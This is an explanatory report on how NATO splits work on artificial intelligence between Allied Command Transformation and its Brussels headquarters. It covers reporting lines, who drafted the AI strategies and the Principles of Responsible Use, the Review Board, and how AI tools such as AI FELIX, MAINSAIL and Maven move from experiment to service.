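# Division of AI responsibilities between NATO Allied Command Transformation and NATO Headquarters

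## The two organisations and how advice on AI reaches the Council

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is an alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. It splits its work on artificial intelligence (AI) between its political headquarters in Brussels and Allied Command Transformation (ACT), a military command in Norfolk, Virginia. Member governments negotiate and agree common policy at NATO Headquarters, while ACT develops the concepts and capabilities that their forces will need later. According to ACT's *The Role of NATO and its Strategic Commands*, ACT dates from June 2003, when NATO began organising its commands by function instead of geography.

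NATO's senior military authority, the Military Committee, also works from Brussels, so the split between the two organisations does not separate civilians from soldiers. ACT's formal advice passes through the Committee on its way to the governments.

Advising, deciding and carrying out decisions are different jobs in NATO, although one body may do two of them. Advisers write papers or make recommendations, which nobody has to follow. The member states decide, either in the North Atlantic Council (the Council), where each has a seat, or in a committee below it. NATO's staffs and commands share the work of turning decisions into directives, software, training and equipment with the member states, which own most of the forces. ACT advises and carries out decisions, but neither it nor the International Staff, the mainly civilian staff at Headquarters, decides policy for the Alliance.

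### Who answers to whom

The Council is NATO's principal political decision-making body. According to NATO's *International Staff* (March 2024), the International Staff has about 1,000 civilians, who work under the Secretary General and prepare and follow up all the Council's business. It then had eight divisions, and the Emerging Security Challenges Division handled AI along with terrorism, hybrid threats, cyber defence and climate security. The structure had changed by March 2026, when NATO's *International Staff officials* listed six divisions. At least two of them work on AI: the Cyber and Digital Transformation Division and the Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments Division.

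On the military side, each member state sends a senior officer, usually of three-star rank, to represent its chief of defence on the Military Committee. (Iceland, which has no armed forces, sends a civilian.) The committee meets at least once a week, and the chiefs of defence usually meet three times a year, according to NATO's *Military Committee* (January 2025). The committee gives the Council military advice and turns the Council's decisions into direction for the commanders below. Its staff, the International Military Staff, numbers about 500 and works in the same building as the civilians. NATO's *International Military Staff* (May 2024) states that the staff prepares the committee's studies and makes sure that military bodies carry out NATO's decisions.

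NATO has two strategic commands under the Military Committee. Allied Command Operations, near Mons in Belgium, plans and runs all NATO military operations under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). ACT, under the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT), prepares for future operations. About 750 people work at its Norfolk headquarters, according to NATO's *Allied Command Transformation* (September 2024). SACT answers to the Military Committee, which is under the Council's political authority.

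SACT and the International Staff both ultimately serve the Council, but through separate reporting chains, and neither commands the other. A member state proposes an officer for the post of SACT, and the Council approves the choice. Once in post, the officer answers to the Military Committee.

### The political route

Officials in the International Staff draft the papers on AI that take the political route. A committee of member states discusses each paper and reports to the Council. The staff then follows up the decision.

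NATO's *Head, Innovation Policy and Ecosystems*, a recruitment notice with a deadline in July 2026, describes a post in the Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments Division. The holder's advisory duties include preparing briefing material for the Council, its committees and the Secretary General's office, and giving advice on the responsible use of data science and AI.

The Digital Policy Committee is now NATO's lead committee for AI, quantum technologies and next-generation communication networks, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026. Its lead role on AI may be fairly new, or NATO may only have stated it recently. NATO's *Digital Policy Committee (DPC)*, from January 2024, lists cyber defence, data standards, interoperability and "relevant emerging and disruptive technologies" among the committee's subjects, but does not name AI. The committee descends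 from a board that the Council created in 1996 to look after consultation, command and control, roughly the systems through which allies confer and direct their forces. The Council gave it its present name in December 2023.

This committee advises the Council, but it also settles key policies itself at its two main meetings a year. Between those meetings, national representatives gather regularly to agree policy and check progress. The committee's members include representatives of the strategic commands as well as the member states, so ACT can express its views through the political route well before a paper reaches the Council. Allied Command Transformation's *Keeping Pace with the Future* (2024) reports that ACT hosted a plenary session of the committee in April 2024, the first such meeting since the Council had approved the new formation. The Military Committee's working group on communication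 and information systems also attended.

Besides receiving papers, the Council holds sessions on technology where the member states' ambassadors meet company executives, so some outside opinion reaches them without passing through a committee.

### The military route, and how far SACT can go alone

Allied Command Transformation (ACT), in Norfolk, advertised in 2026 for a head of its section on AI capability development and governance. The duties include leading the drafting of policy papers for ACT and for the two strategic commands jointly, and coordinating ACT's input with Headquarters. The section head also contributes to the advice that NATO's military authorities give the Council on data science and AI, though that advice is no longer ACT's own when it reaches the Council.

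Advice on AI goes first to the Military Committee. The International Military Staff prepares assessments there and proposes courses of action, and as of May 2024 its Policy and Capabilities Division was responsible for transformation issues. The national military representatives then have to reach consensus. According to NATO's *Military organisation and structures* (September 2025), the committee works with the two commanders to bring their assessments and recommendations before the Council, and adds an analysis that puts them in a wider context and takes account of each country's concerns. The Chair of the Military Committee represents the committee at the Council, according to NATO's description of the post.

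The committee's advice needs the agreement of all the chiefs of defence, so a single country can soften or hold up an ACT recommendation, on AI or any other subject, before the ambassadors see it. A recommendation that does get through carries the backing of every member's military leadership, which a paper from ACT alone would lack.

It is less clear whether SACT can bypass the Military Committee. NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT)*, from September 2024, comes closest to a public answer. It says that SACT makes recommendations on transformation to NATO's "political and military authorities", a phrase that on its own would include the Council. But for day-to-day business SACT does this by reporting to the Military Committee, with direct access to the chiefs of defence and freedom to communicate with national authorities when the work requires it. The document does not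 mention direct access to the Council or the Secretary General, or explain what happens with business that is not day-to-day.

According to an older NATO description of the office, SACT was responsible to the Military Committee for recommendations on transformation, and worked under the committee's direction even on tasks that the Council assigned.

On the published evidence, SACT can press an AI proposal on the Military Committee, the chiefs of defence and national capitals, and ACT's representatives can argue for it in the Digital Policy Committee, but SACT has no stated right to present it to the Council in person. NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)*, from July 2025, describes the same reporting line and direct access to the chiefs of defence for the operational commander. The full terms of reference may give either commander more than these public summaries show, and nothing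 in the summaries stops the Council or the Secretary General from asking to hear SACT.

### Where the two routes meet on AI

In January 2026 NATO published the Alliance Digital Strategy, which covers digital services in general. AI is a large part of the strategy. NATO is to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in those services, taking into account the six Principles of Responsible Use it has agreed for military AI. The strategy's "Roles and responsibilities" section sets out who does what.

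The Digital Policy Committee is responsible for most of the work. It must keep the strategy up to date and revise the plan for carrying it out, the Digital Transformation Implementation Strategy, as needed. The Council regularly receives measurements of progress under that plan. One indicator is the gain in operational effectiveness that NATO can attribute to AI and automated decision support, so the Council should eventually receive some evidence of results as well as plans.

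The committee must also "regularly inform and consult with the Military Committee" to keep digital work in line with the Warfare Development Agenda, the ACT-led programme for developing the Alliance's future military capabilities. The formal link between the Brussels committee that steers the digital work and ACT in Norfolk therefore runs through the Military Committee. This part of the strategy does not mention ACT by name.

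The Military Committee is consulted on the digital plan, but the strategy gives it no veto. A serious clash between the two committees seems unlikely to last, because the same 32 governments sit on both. The strategy relies on this shared membership. National representatives on NATO's other senior committees are to explain the strategy to their capitals and coordinate to keep policy coherent.

The strategy assigns its implementation to the heads of the bodies in the NATO Enterprise, which comprises NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies. They coordinate in a Senior Executive Group overseen by the Secretary General. ACT belongs to the NATO Enterprise, so SACT presumably takes part, although the strategy does not list the group's members. If so, SACT can deal with the Secretary General there without going through the Military Committee. However, the group handles implementation and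 gives SACT no new way to advise the Council.

NATO Enterprise bodies must apply the strategy's principles. For member states the strategy is advice to follow "where appropriate", but it becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks that NATO uses for political and military consultation and for its operations.

The routes also meet at staff level. NATO's *Director Readiness and Operations*, a recruitment notice with a January 2026 deadline, describes the Cyber and Digital Transformation Division as a joint body of the International Staff and the International Military Staff. An Assistant Secretary General leads it, with a civilian and a military deputy. According to the military deputy's official NATO biography, *Brigadier General Miguel Ángel Guil García*, he took up the post in September 2025 and must coordinate the division's work with the International Military Staff. He previously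 ran the NATO Digital Staff, which supported the Digital Policy Committee and advised the Military Committee's working group. Mixed staffing predates the division. In May 2024, the Headquarters staff for consultation, command and control already reported to both a civilian Assistant Secretary General and the head of the International Military Staff.

The head of the division is also NATO's Chief Information Officer, who answers to the Secretary General and develops directives on information technology for the whole NATO Enterprise. These directives are the closest the civilian side comes to giving ACT instructions. They cover the acquisition and use of information technology, including a good deal of AI, while the Military Committee directs ACT's military work.

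### The Chief Scientist and the Advisory Group

Two specialist advisers are somewhat separate from these routes. At least one, the NATO Chief Scientist, is active. The Council appointed Steen Søndergaard to the post on the recommendation of the Science and Technology Board, and he began a three-year term on 1 July 2025 (NATO, 2025). He chairs that board, which governs NATO's research organisation and its network of several thousand scientists.

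On paper, the Chief Scientist is closer to the Council than SACT is. The NATO Science & Technology Board's *NATO Chief Scientist's Pool of Experts 2026* (2026) lists the Council among the senior leaders he advises, along with the Military Committee and the national armaments directors. The board he chairs, however, reports to the Council through those other two bodies, according to a 2026 NATO recruitment notice.

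The Science and Technology Board's document also describes two occasions when such advice was needed. In one, the Secretary General's office wanted advice on scientific trends that might affect policy over the following six to nine months, and the Chief Scientist's office had two days to answer. In the other, the Council needed scientific advice during an exercise called at short notice. Neither request concerned AI by name. The Chief Scientist's office has only a small advice team, so in 2025 it set up a pool of outside experts, whom member states nominate for three years and who give about five days a year on average. AI is one of the fields on the nomination form, though the 2026 call for new experts asked for eight others, including hypersonics and synthetic biology. In *NATO’s Chief Scientist* (2025), an interview published by the NATO Defense College, Søndergaard named AI and biotechnology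 among the technologies likely to matter most for future warfare.

The other adviser, the Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, has probably lapsed. The Secretary General set it up in July 2020, and its name uses NATO's term for a set of priority technologies that includes AI. It had 12 members from companies and universities. Member states nominated candidates and the Secretary General selected the members, according to *The Secretary General of NATO has selected the members*, an announcement from the Polish cybersecurity forum CYBERSEC. NATO's introduction of the members said the group made its recommendations to the Innovation Board, an internal body of senior NATO leaders. The group was therefore one step further from the Council than the Chief Scientist was.

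The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies published advice that dealt more with institutions than with AI. Its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) examined a new accelerator for start-ups, a venture capital fund and a policy for recruiting technical talent. The report welcomed NATO's first AI strategy in a sentence of the foreword.

A second group of 12 followed in autumn 2022. NATO gave it a two-year mandate, and it first met in Brussels on 24 October (NATO, 2022). That mandate would have run out in autumn 2024. NATO's overview of November 2026 mentions the group only in a timeline of past events, which has no entry for it after April 2022, and does not list it among the bodies now working on innovation. The public record shows no third group and no notice of closure.

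## Who writes NATO's AI policy

NATO's AI policy grew out of a roadmap for new technologies that ACT began work on in 2018. Every drafter since 2020 whom public sources identify was working for the International Staff in Brussels or had recently left it. Member governments approved each of the main documents, through their defence ministers or at a summit of their leaders.

### From ACT's roadmap to the Innovation Unit

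Allied Command Transformation (ACT) wrote in May 2019 that it had initiated the Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Roadmap in 2018, using a bottom-up approach. In *Innovation as Adaptation*, a German Marshall Fund policy brief, Soare (2021) also credits ACT with first developing the roadmap.

NATO announced that General André Lanata, then SACT, hosted the members of the Council and the Military Committee on 1 October 2019 to discuss disruptive technologies. So SACT has discussed a technological subject with the Council's members in person at least once, whatever the day-to-day reporting line. Whether Lanata showed them a draft of the roadmap is not public.

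NATO's leaders agreed the roadmap that December. According to NATO's timeline of its technology policy, it covered seven fields: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonics, and space. It was meant to structure NATO's work and help member states think through what the technologies meant for defence. On AI, it was mainly a plan for making policy. No public source explains how much of ACT's draft remained in the final version, or who in Brussels reworked it.

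The Innovation Board was set up in 2020. According to Soare, its job was to implement the roadmap and coordinate innovation policy. The Innovation Unit, a team in the International Staff's Emerging Security Challenges Division, was responsible for drafting AI policy.

*Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence* (Christie 2022) says the Innovation Unit began in 2019, but Soare says 2020. The earlier date is probably right, because Edward Hunter Christie had been the unit's deputy head.

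Christie also dates a sister team, the Data Policy Unit, to 2019. It worked out how NATO should treat data as a strategic resource, while the Innovation Unit looked for ways to speed up technology adoption and finance innovation. The Innovation Unit's best-known products are two schemes that NATO announced in October 2021. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) involves every member state and gives selected companies access to test centres, mentors and military users. The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund of up to €1 billion, which member states can choose to join. Seventeen had joined when NATO announced it, and 24 had by 2024.

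### The white papers and the 2021 strategy

Christie was the lead author of NATO's 2020 white papers on AI and on autonomous technologies, according to his Aspen Institute biography. The Innovation Board presented these papers and others on the remaining priority technologies.

In November 2020 NATO published an article by Christie that gives some idea of the unit's thinking. He used the RAND think tank's division of military AI into three types. Enterprise AI covers areas such as personnel and finance systems, where a failure does little immediate harm. Operational AI, such as the control software of an unmanned vehicle, works in much less controlled conditions, and its failures may kill people. Mission support, which includes logistics and some intelligence work, falls between the two. Christie suggested that NATO could use these levels of risk when setting priorities and principles.

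He also argued that responsible use and fast adoption reinforce each other, because a principle can become an engineering requirement. If a system must be governable, for example, its designers have to give people a way to disengage it when it misbehaves. The member states were still consulting one another. They could start from principles that some governments had already adopted and from 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that a UN group of governmental experts had drawn up.

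Christie left the staff in 2020 but was NATO's lead consultant on its AI Strategy in 2021. The strategy refers to the same enterprise, mission support and operational levels, and its wording on governability is close to his article's, so much of the Innovation Unit's earlier work seems to have carried over. Defence ministers endorsed the strategy in October 2021, together with a policy on the use of data.

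There is much less evidence of ACT's input. ACT does not appear as an author or reviewer in any public account of the white papers or the strategy, although it could have commented through the Military Committee. ACT was, however, working on the related subject of data exploitation. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation by an adviser at Headquarters, lists a data exploitation programme under the ACT-led Warfare Development Agenda among NATO's policy milestones of 2021.

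The strategy has four aims:

- to encourage the responsible development and use of AI in defence
- to speed up its adoption and keep the member states' systems interoperable
- to protect NATO's own AI and its ability to innovate
- to guard against malicious use of AI by others

NATO's public summary also commits NATO to assessing risks or impacts before it deploys an AI capability, holding regular talks with technology companies and working with civilian standards bodies. NATO and the member states should develop security certification requirements for AI, with audits that stress-test systems.

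The Principles of Responsible Use are at the centre of the strategy. NATO and the member states committed themselves to six of them, which apply throughout the life of an AI application:

- **Lawfulness:** Developers and users must follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** People must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and humans must remain clearly responsible.
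- **Explainability and traceability:** People must be able to understand an application well enough for its purpose, and to review its sources and procedures.
- **Reliability:** Each application needs a well-defined use, and testing must cover its safety, security and robustness in that use.
- **Governability:** People must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
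- **Bias mitigation:** Developers and users must take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

The principles do not change existing legal obligations. According to the summary, they are a baseline, and some member states already had national principles.

### The 2024 revision and a change of drafter

C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (November 2023) reported that NATO would extend its AI strategy to cover generative AI. By then or soon afterwards, a different team was handling AI policy.

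NATO's *Officer, Responsible AI*, a job advertisement with a deadline in February 2024, places the post in the Data and Artificial Intelligence Policy Unit, which led on the responsible use of data and AI. The unit was in the Emerging Security Challenges Division, which the advertisement calls by a new name, the Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division. (NATO's general description of the International Staff still used the old name that March.) The officer would support the review of the AI Strategy, write papers for committees to discuss and help develop policy on generative AI.

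This unit was probably the old Data Policy Unit with a wider remit. Nguyen's May 2024 presentation still gave the Data Policy Unit's mailbox as its contact address. The Innovation Unit also still existed, and the new officer was to work closely with it. Responsibility for AI policy therefore seems to have passed from the Innovation Unit to its sister unit between 2021 and early 2024, though no public source gives the date or the reason.

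According to the same advertisement, the officer would work closely with the Innovation Unit, the NATO Military Authorities, the NATO Digital Staff and DIANA, and would deal with national delegations and members of the Review Board. The strategic commands, which include ACT, appear in a longer list of bodies with which the officer would cooperate "as necessary". This suggests a secondary role for ACT, although "NATO Military Authorities" is a broad label that may include it.

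Nguyen said the revision aimed to speed up responsible adoption of AI. NATO's leaders endorsed the revision at their Washington summit in July 2024. Defence ministers, one level below the leaders, had endorsed the original.

The revised strategy keeps the four aims and six principles almost unchanged but lists nine desired outcomes, up from six. Several concern getting AI into service. NATO wants more AI uses for its own bodies to move into capability development, and member states to make measurable commitments through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which sets their capability targets. Other outcomes include a better-trained workforce, AI systems that work together across the Alliance, and shared testing arrangements that draw on DIANA's network of test centres. NATO's public summary calls it "vital" to use technologies such as generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible. It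 also raises newer concerns, such as a shrinking supply of good public training data, AI's energy use, and AI-enabled disinformation during elections.

Some of these outcomes, especially those on capability development, seem to fall within ACT's work. But the public summaries of both strategies mention neither ACT nor the International Staff. They assign most tasks to "NATO", "Allies" or both, so they do not specify which NATO body does what.

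### Who drafts AI policy after the 2025 reorganisation

In September 2025 NATO began to cut posts and merge functions at Headquarters under Secretary General Mark Rutte. LRT, the Lithuanian public broadcaster, reported sharply different views of his motives. Gerlinde Niehus, a former NATO official, thought Rutte was imitating the cuts in Washington to please President Trump. Lithuania's ambassador to NATO, Darius Jauniškis, thought the new Secretary General was trying to make a slow bureaucracy more efficient. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, another former NATO official, favoured a leaner staff but doubted that moving people between divisions would change much. They discussed the cuts as a whole and did not mention AI.

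By March 2026 NATO no longer listed the Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division, and its former head, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, led the new Cyber and Digital Transformation Division. NATO had also merged its separate Chief Information Officer's office into the new division, according to The Stack's *NATO disbands discrete CIO Office*. Gernot Friedrich, who heads interoperability and standardisation at Headquarters, welcomed the higher standing this gave cyber work, saying the cyber community was no longer "somewhere in the basement", according to AFCEA's *NATO Official Calls for 'Strategic' Digital Transformation*.

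The division's Strategy and Policy Directorate is now the most likely drafter of AI policy. One of its sections develops the Alliance Digital Strategy and associated policies, and studies emerging and disruptive technologies, according to NATO's job advertisement *Officer, Policy and Committee Coordination* (2025). The officer would also draft documents for the Digital Policy Committee, the lead committee for AI. This evidence is indirect, because the advertisement does not mention AI by name and there is no public record of what happened to the Data and Artificial Intelligence Policy Unit.

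The Innovation Unit's other work appears to have gone to the Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments Division. A 2026 NATO vacancy notice describes that division as working with "innovation ecosystems and industry" to deliver military capabilities. The duties of the division's Head, Innovation Policy and Ecosystems resemble the old unit's work and include some advice on AI, so two divisions may still contribute to AI policy. DIANA has become a NATO agency, and the Innovation Fund has its own investment team.

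Reports from the time of the cuts do not reliably show where each subject ended up. LRT expected the staff working on climate and energy security to move to the Defence Policy and Planning Division. But NATO's *Officer, Standards Engineering*, a post description from 2026, puts energy security under Cyber and Digital Transformation.

### The Review Board and its certification standard

In October 2022, defence ministers agreed to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the six principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. Member states and NATO bodies can also use the Board to compare their methods.

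The clearest public evidence that Allied Command Transformation (ACT) helps make AI policy is its role on the Review Board. ACT calls itself the Board's "co-lead" in a 2026 advertisement for an AI section head, who would support the Board and contribute to policies and principles on responsible AI. ACT does not name the other lead there or explain how the two divide the work. The other lead is probably an office of the International Staff, since the Data and Artificial Intelligence Policy Unit supported the Board in 2024.

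Under NATO's published mandate for the Board, the people in charge of NATO's AI projects must periodically assess how well they follow the principles. NATO bodies must also comply with a certification standard for responsible AI, "once issued". The Board is to develop this as a process standard, which would presumably cover how teams build and check AI systems. The mandate does not give the Board power to inspect a project, stop it or impose a penalty. The Board is also not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

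The Board's tools are voluntary for member states. The mandate does not explain why, but possible reasons are that most of the forces belong to member states and that some governments had their own principles before NATO did. The 2021 commitment is firmer because every member government endorsed the principles themselves, though the public summary contains no means of enforcing them. The Alliance Digital Strategy's phrase "with consideration for" the principles is looser than the 2021 promise to develop and deploy AI in accordance with them.

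The certification standard seems to have missed its deadline. The Board started work on it at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to be complete by the end of that year. In early 2024, NATO was still recruiting the Responsible AI officer who would help develop it. The revised strategy of July 2024 treated certification as an area where NATO still had to establish a baseline of good practice. NATO's timeline, updated in November 2026, records the start of work on the standard but not its completion.

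NATO may have issued the standard internally, but there is no public sign of it. Without the standard, the self-assessments are the only check that the mandate imposes on NATO bodies.

### American policy and the strategy

The strategy also depends on member states continuing to share the concerns that led to it. The International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia (ICDS 2026) argued in November that the United States had "cast aside many of the concerns" behind the strategy. The institute points to a presidential memorandum calling for faster military use of the most advanced AI, and to a new Pentagon strategy that puts speed ahead of regulation. It says European governments had assumed that American policy would stay within the agreed principles and that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would comply with them.

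This argument concerns American policy. NATO has not withdrawn or rewritten the principles. All the member states, including the European ones, endorsed a revised strategy in 2024 that aimed at faster adoption of AI, so the wish for speed is not only American. But if Washington stops applying the principles to its own systems, the Review Board has no power to make it comply.

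## Who puts NATO's AI policy into practice

Several organisations share the work of turning NATO's AI policy into tools. Usually an operational command has a need and ACT works out what would meet it. The member states then agree to pay, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys the system, and the command puts it into service. ACT also runs its own experiments, and some of its AI tools began that way. Allied Command Operations adopted the AI system Maven in 2025 outside this usual process, with little visible help from ACT.

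### From a military need to a working tool

ACT calls its four functions decipher, design, develop and deliver. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability* (2026), staff look for new threats and for gaps in what allied forces can do. They turn their findings into concepts and options, and test those with member states and companies. Then they give decision-makers the results and suggest ways to adopt what worked. In 2025 ACT increasingly did these jobs in parallel, and accepted that early versions of a tool might be incomplete.

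ACT often has a partner build the prototype. Two regular partners, both working under ACT's science and technology programme, are NCIA and the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation, a NATO laboratory in Italy. Some prototypes then go to the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where engineers check whether systems from different countries and commands can exchange data. After validating a project, ACT hands it over to NATO's commands and agencies for full adoption, according to ACT's *Advancing Innovation* (2025).

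AI tools also need data in a form they can use, and the Warfare Development Agenda covers this through its Data Exploitation Programme. According to *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the programme brings together leaders from NATO's operational and transformation commands, who turn practical needs into specific uses for data, encourage responsible sharing, and try to make NATO's systems compatible. ACT also has a data science and AI branch, which trains staff to use large language models and runs a network of experts. The public descriptions of the programme give neither a budget nor a list of finished projects, so its progress is hard to judge.

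The programme now falls under an Alliance-wide policy. In February 2025 the Council approved NATO's first comprehensive data strategy, according to a presentation in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* by Gustave, chief data officer at the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), the headquarters of Allied Command Operations. The strategy is meant to consolidate NATO's existing data work and set common rules for it. NATO has not made public how the strategy divides that work between ACT and the other bodies.

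### The Adoption Board

On 10 September 2025, ACT held the first meeting of its Adoption Board, which is supposed to get promising ideas into use faster. Specialists pitched projects directly to SACT, Admiral Pierre Vandier, and other senior ACT leaders. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) compared the format to the television programme *Shark Tank*.

The Board chose several "beacon projects", ACT's term for its priority efforts. They covered counter-drone systems, an underwater surveillance network, a targeting network and the use of AI in military exercises. The Board also decided to keep investing in two programmes that ACT had launched earlier that year. SINBAD uses commercial satellites to watch large areas for signs of threats, and Task Force X tests uncrewed boats in the Baltic Sea.

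So the Board can pick projects and continue ACT's investment in them. ACT has not said how much money the Board controls or how it decides, although the pitches went to SACT, who presumably makes the final decision. ACT wants the projects to fit with NATO's common-funded programmes, which all member states pay for together. That suggests the Board does not control common funding. There is also no public sign that the Board can require an operational command or a member state to adopt anything.

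### AI FELIX, from idea to service

ACT's best-documented AI tool is AI FELIX, which sorts incoming correspondence. Before it existed, two people at ACT's headquarters spent their working days reading 100 to 200 formal documents. They filed each one, recorded details such as its author and classification, and checked whether it required the command to act. If it did, they opened a task for the command's executives to review. About 40 people did the same job across NATO's command structure.

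The idea came from Simon Purton, who worked on capability requirements at ACT. He proposed an AI experiment to the command's leaders but "couldn't really get any traction", as he recalled in The Three Swords' *NATO's First Machine-Learning Tool* (2024). He attributed this to the leaders having very large ambitions while his proposal was modest. He entered it in ACT's Innovation Challenge instead, and it won. The project's fact sheet, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Artificial Intelligence Front End Learning Information Execution (AI FELIX)* (2023), names Purton as the sponsor and Colonel Sean Lewis, also of ACT, as the customer.

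Several ACT branches worked with NCIA to develop the tool, which sorts the command's correspondence. The team modelled the command's written rules for handling correspondence, then trained the tool on about 20,000 real documents because staff sometimes make judgements that the rules do not cover. By the end of 2019, the tool was doing the sorting and people were reviewing its recommendations. The team named it after Yeoman First Class Felix, one of the two people who had sorted the correspondence by hand.

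ACT's fact sheet gives an average processing time of 27 seconds per document, against 5 to 10 minutes for a person. Purton's colleague Arnau Pons put the time saved at 80%. The fact sheet's figures imply a saving of more than 90%, so his figure may include the time people spend checking. Pons also said the tool was no worse than people at judging what a document was and who should read it. Neither he nor the fact sheet gives an error rate or explains how ACT ran the comparison.

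Turning the prototype into a service took several more years. In 2023 ACT and the IT company CGI began adapting it for wider use on NATO's classified network, with no connection to the internet. CGI reports that the correspondence module was running at 27 locations by autumn 2024, and that ACT wanted two more modules by the end of that year, one to track tasks and one to act as a personal assistant for staff.

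The number of people who use AI FELIX is less clear. In the 2024 interview, Pons estimated that its document recommendation service had about 600 users, while Purton expected AI FELIX to reach more than 15,000 staff by the end of the year. In April 2025, ACT's figure of over 20,000 users was still an expectation. CGI's figure of 30,000 is the number of users the system could support.

All these results come from people with a stake in the project. CGI is the contractor, and The Three Swords is the magazine of the Joint Warfare Centre, one of ACT's training centres. The tool's spread to other headquarters is better supported than the time savings, since both ACT and CGI describe it in some detail. No outside body has published a test of the tool.

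The same team later developed AIDA, an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language. It uses a large language model to search hundreds of thousands of NATO documents and cites the ones it used for each answer so the user can check them. As of April 2025, ACT planned to add document drafting and links to other NATO systems.

There is no public record of a review of AI FELIX against the Principles of Responsible Use, though ACT may have carried one out without publishing it. The first version came two years before the principles, but the expansion with CGI began after NATO had agreed to create the Review Board. ACT knew the requirements well, as it was co-chairing the Board in April 2025 with the Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber at Headquarters. That month, ACT stated that it develops all its AI for wargaming in line with the principles, but it made no such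 statement about AI FELIX. Some of AI FELIX's features do fit the principles, including AIDA's citations and human review of the sorting.

### Four other tools

ACT has published much less about its other AI projects. The table gives the latest clear status of three tools that ACT described in October 2025 and of a model for Ukraine described in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026).

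| Tool | Purpose | Builder | Intended user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAINSAIL | Combines sonar, radar, satellite and open-source data to spot unusual activity near undersea cables and pipelines | Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation | Allied Maritime Command | Trials since 2024; initial operational capability due by the end of 2025 |
| Joint ISR Asset Planner | Plans the use of aircraft, drones and satellites for intelligence and surveillance | NCIA | Operational commanders and their staffs | Tested in exercises in 2024 and 2025; not yet a full capability in October 2025 |
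| MDO AI | Answers questions from NATO doctrine and live operational data | NCIA | Operational headquarters | Prototype, with a pilot under way in October 2025 |
| Model for Ukraine | Analyses the movement patterns of Russian forces | ACT | Ukrainian forces | Integration under way in June 2026; not yet in use at the front |

MAINSAIL seems to be the furthest along, but it is unclear whether it met its deadline. Before the NATO summit in July 2026, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) promoted MAINSAIL without saying whether it had reached initial operational capability. ACT also reports that Allied Air Command praised the efficiency of the Joint ISR Asset Planner. Praise from a user would be useful evidence, but this praise is public only in ACT's words.

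Talia Beech, a technical adviser at ACT, first developed the model used in the Ukrainian project to study where endangered birds gather and how many there are. She found that the same methods worked for military movements. ACT and the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre are now connecting the model to DELTA, Ukraine's digital command system.

More than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces use DELTA, according to ACT. They are the model's potential users, but nobody at the front was using it in June. Although Beech spoke of seeing the technology move into "real operational use", ACT's article shows that the integration was unfinished.

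### Where ACT's role ends

An experiment can start inside ACT, but a system that the member states pay for together has to go through a longer process. The current version, which NATO approved in 2018, has six stages and four points at which NATO's governing bodies decide whether to continue. Allied Command Operations identifies the capability it needs. ACT, as the "Capability Requirement Authority", turns that need into a programme plan and passes it to the agency or country that will carry it out. In about 2023, ACT was managing more than 30 such programmes, many of them for communications or buildings.

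The ARTEMIS targeting programme is a current example of how the work is divided. The Council has approved the programme's development strategy. In early 2026 ACT asked member states, companies and universities for ideas on one of the programme's four projects. This project will help staff locate targets, choose suitable weapons and estimate collateral damage. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advanced Target Development for Next NATO Joint Targeting Capability* (2026), ACT will use the replies to work out the project's scope, schedule and cost, and NCIA will handle procurement. The request lists technical contacts at ACT, NCIA and SHAPE. It does not mention AI, but an AI system that relied on common funding would normally follow the same process.

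Funding involves more bodies. According to NATO's *2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan*, military budget holders submit their requirements to the Military Committee. Host nations, NATO's term for the countries or agencies that carry out common-funded projects, submit the requirements for their investment projects. The Military Committee, the Investment Committee and the Budget Committee assess these requests and send their conclusions to the Resource Policy and Planning Board, which draws up a five-year plan.

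The Council makes the final decision on the plan. It approved the 2027–2031 plan on 22 July 2026, with a ceiling of €6.5 billion for 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO approves 27 billion euros for fuel infrastructure* (2026). The ceiling covers all common funding, and the share for AI is not public.

ACT therefore has a good deal of influence over what NATO asks for but much less over when it arrives. Lieutenant General David Julazadeh, a former deputy chief of staff for capability development at ACT, wrote in *NATO's capability development* (2025) that the holder of that post coordinates work across Headquarters and the procurement agencies only informally. The holder has no authority to set or enforce deadlines, he wrote.

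NCIA builds prototypes for ACT, such as MDO AI, and buys finished systems for the operational commands. AI FELIX fits the standard model less well because ACT was both its developer and its first user, and stayed closely involved while CGI introduced the tool to other headquarters. Who pays to keep it running is not public.

### Task Force Maven

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that combines data from separate command systems and applies AI models to it for intelligence, targeting and planning. NCIA completed the purchase for Allied Command Operations on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the process took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history.

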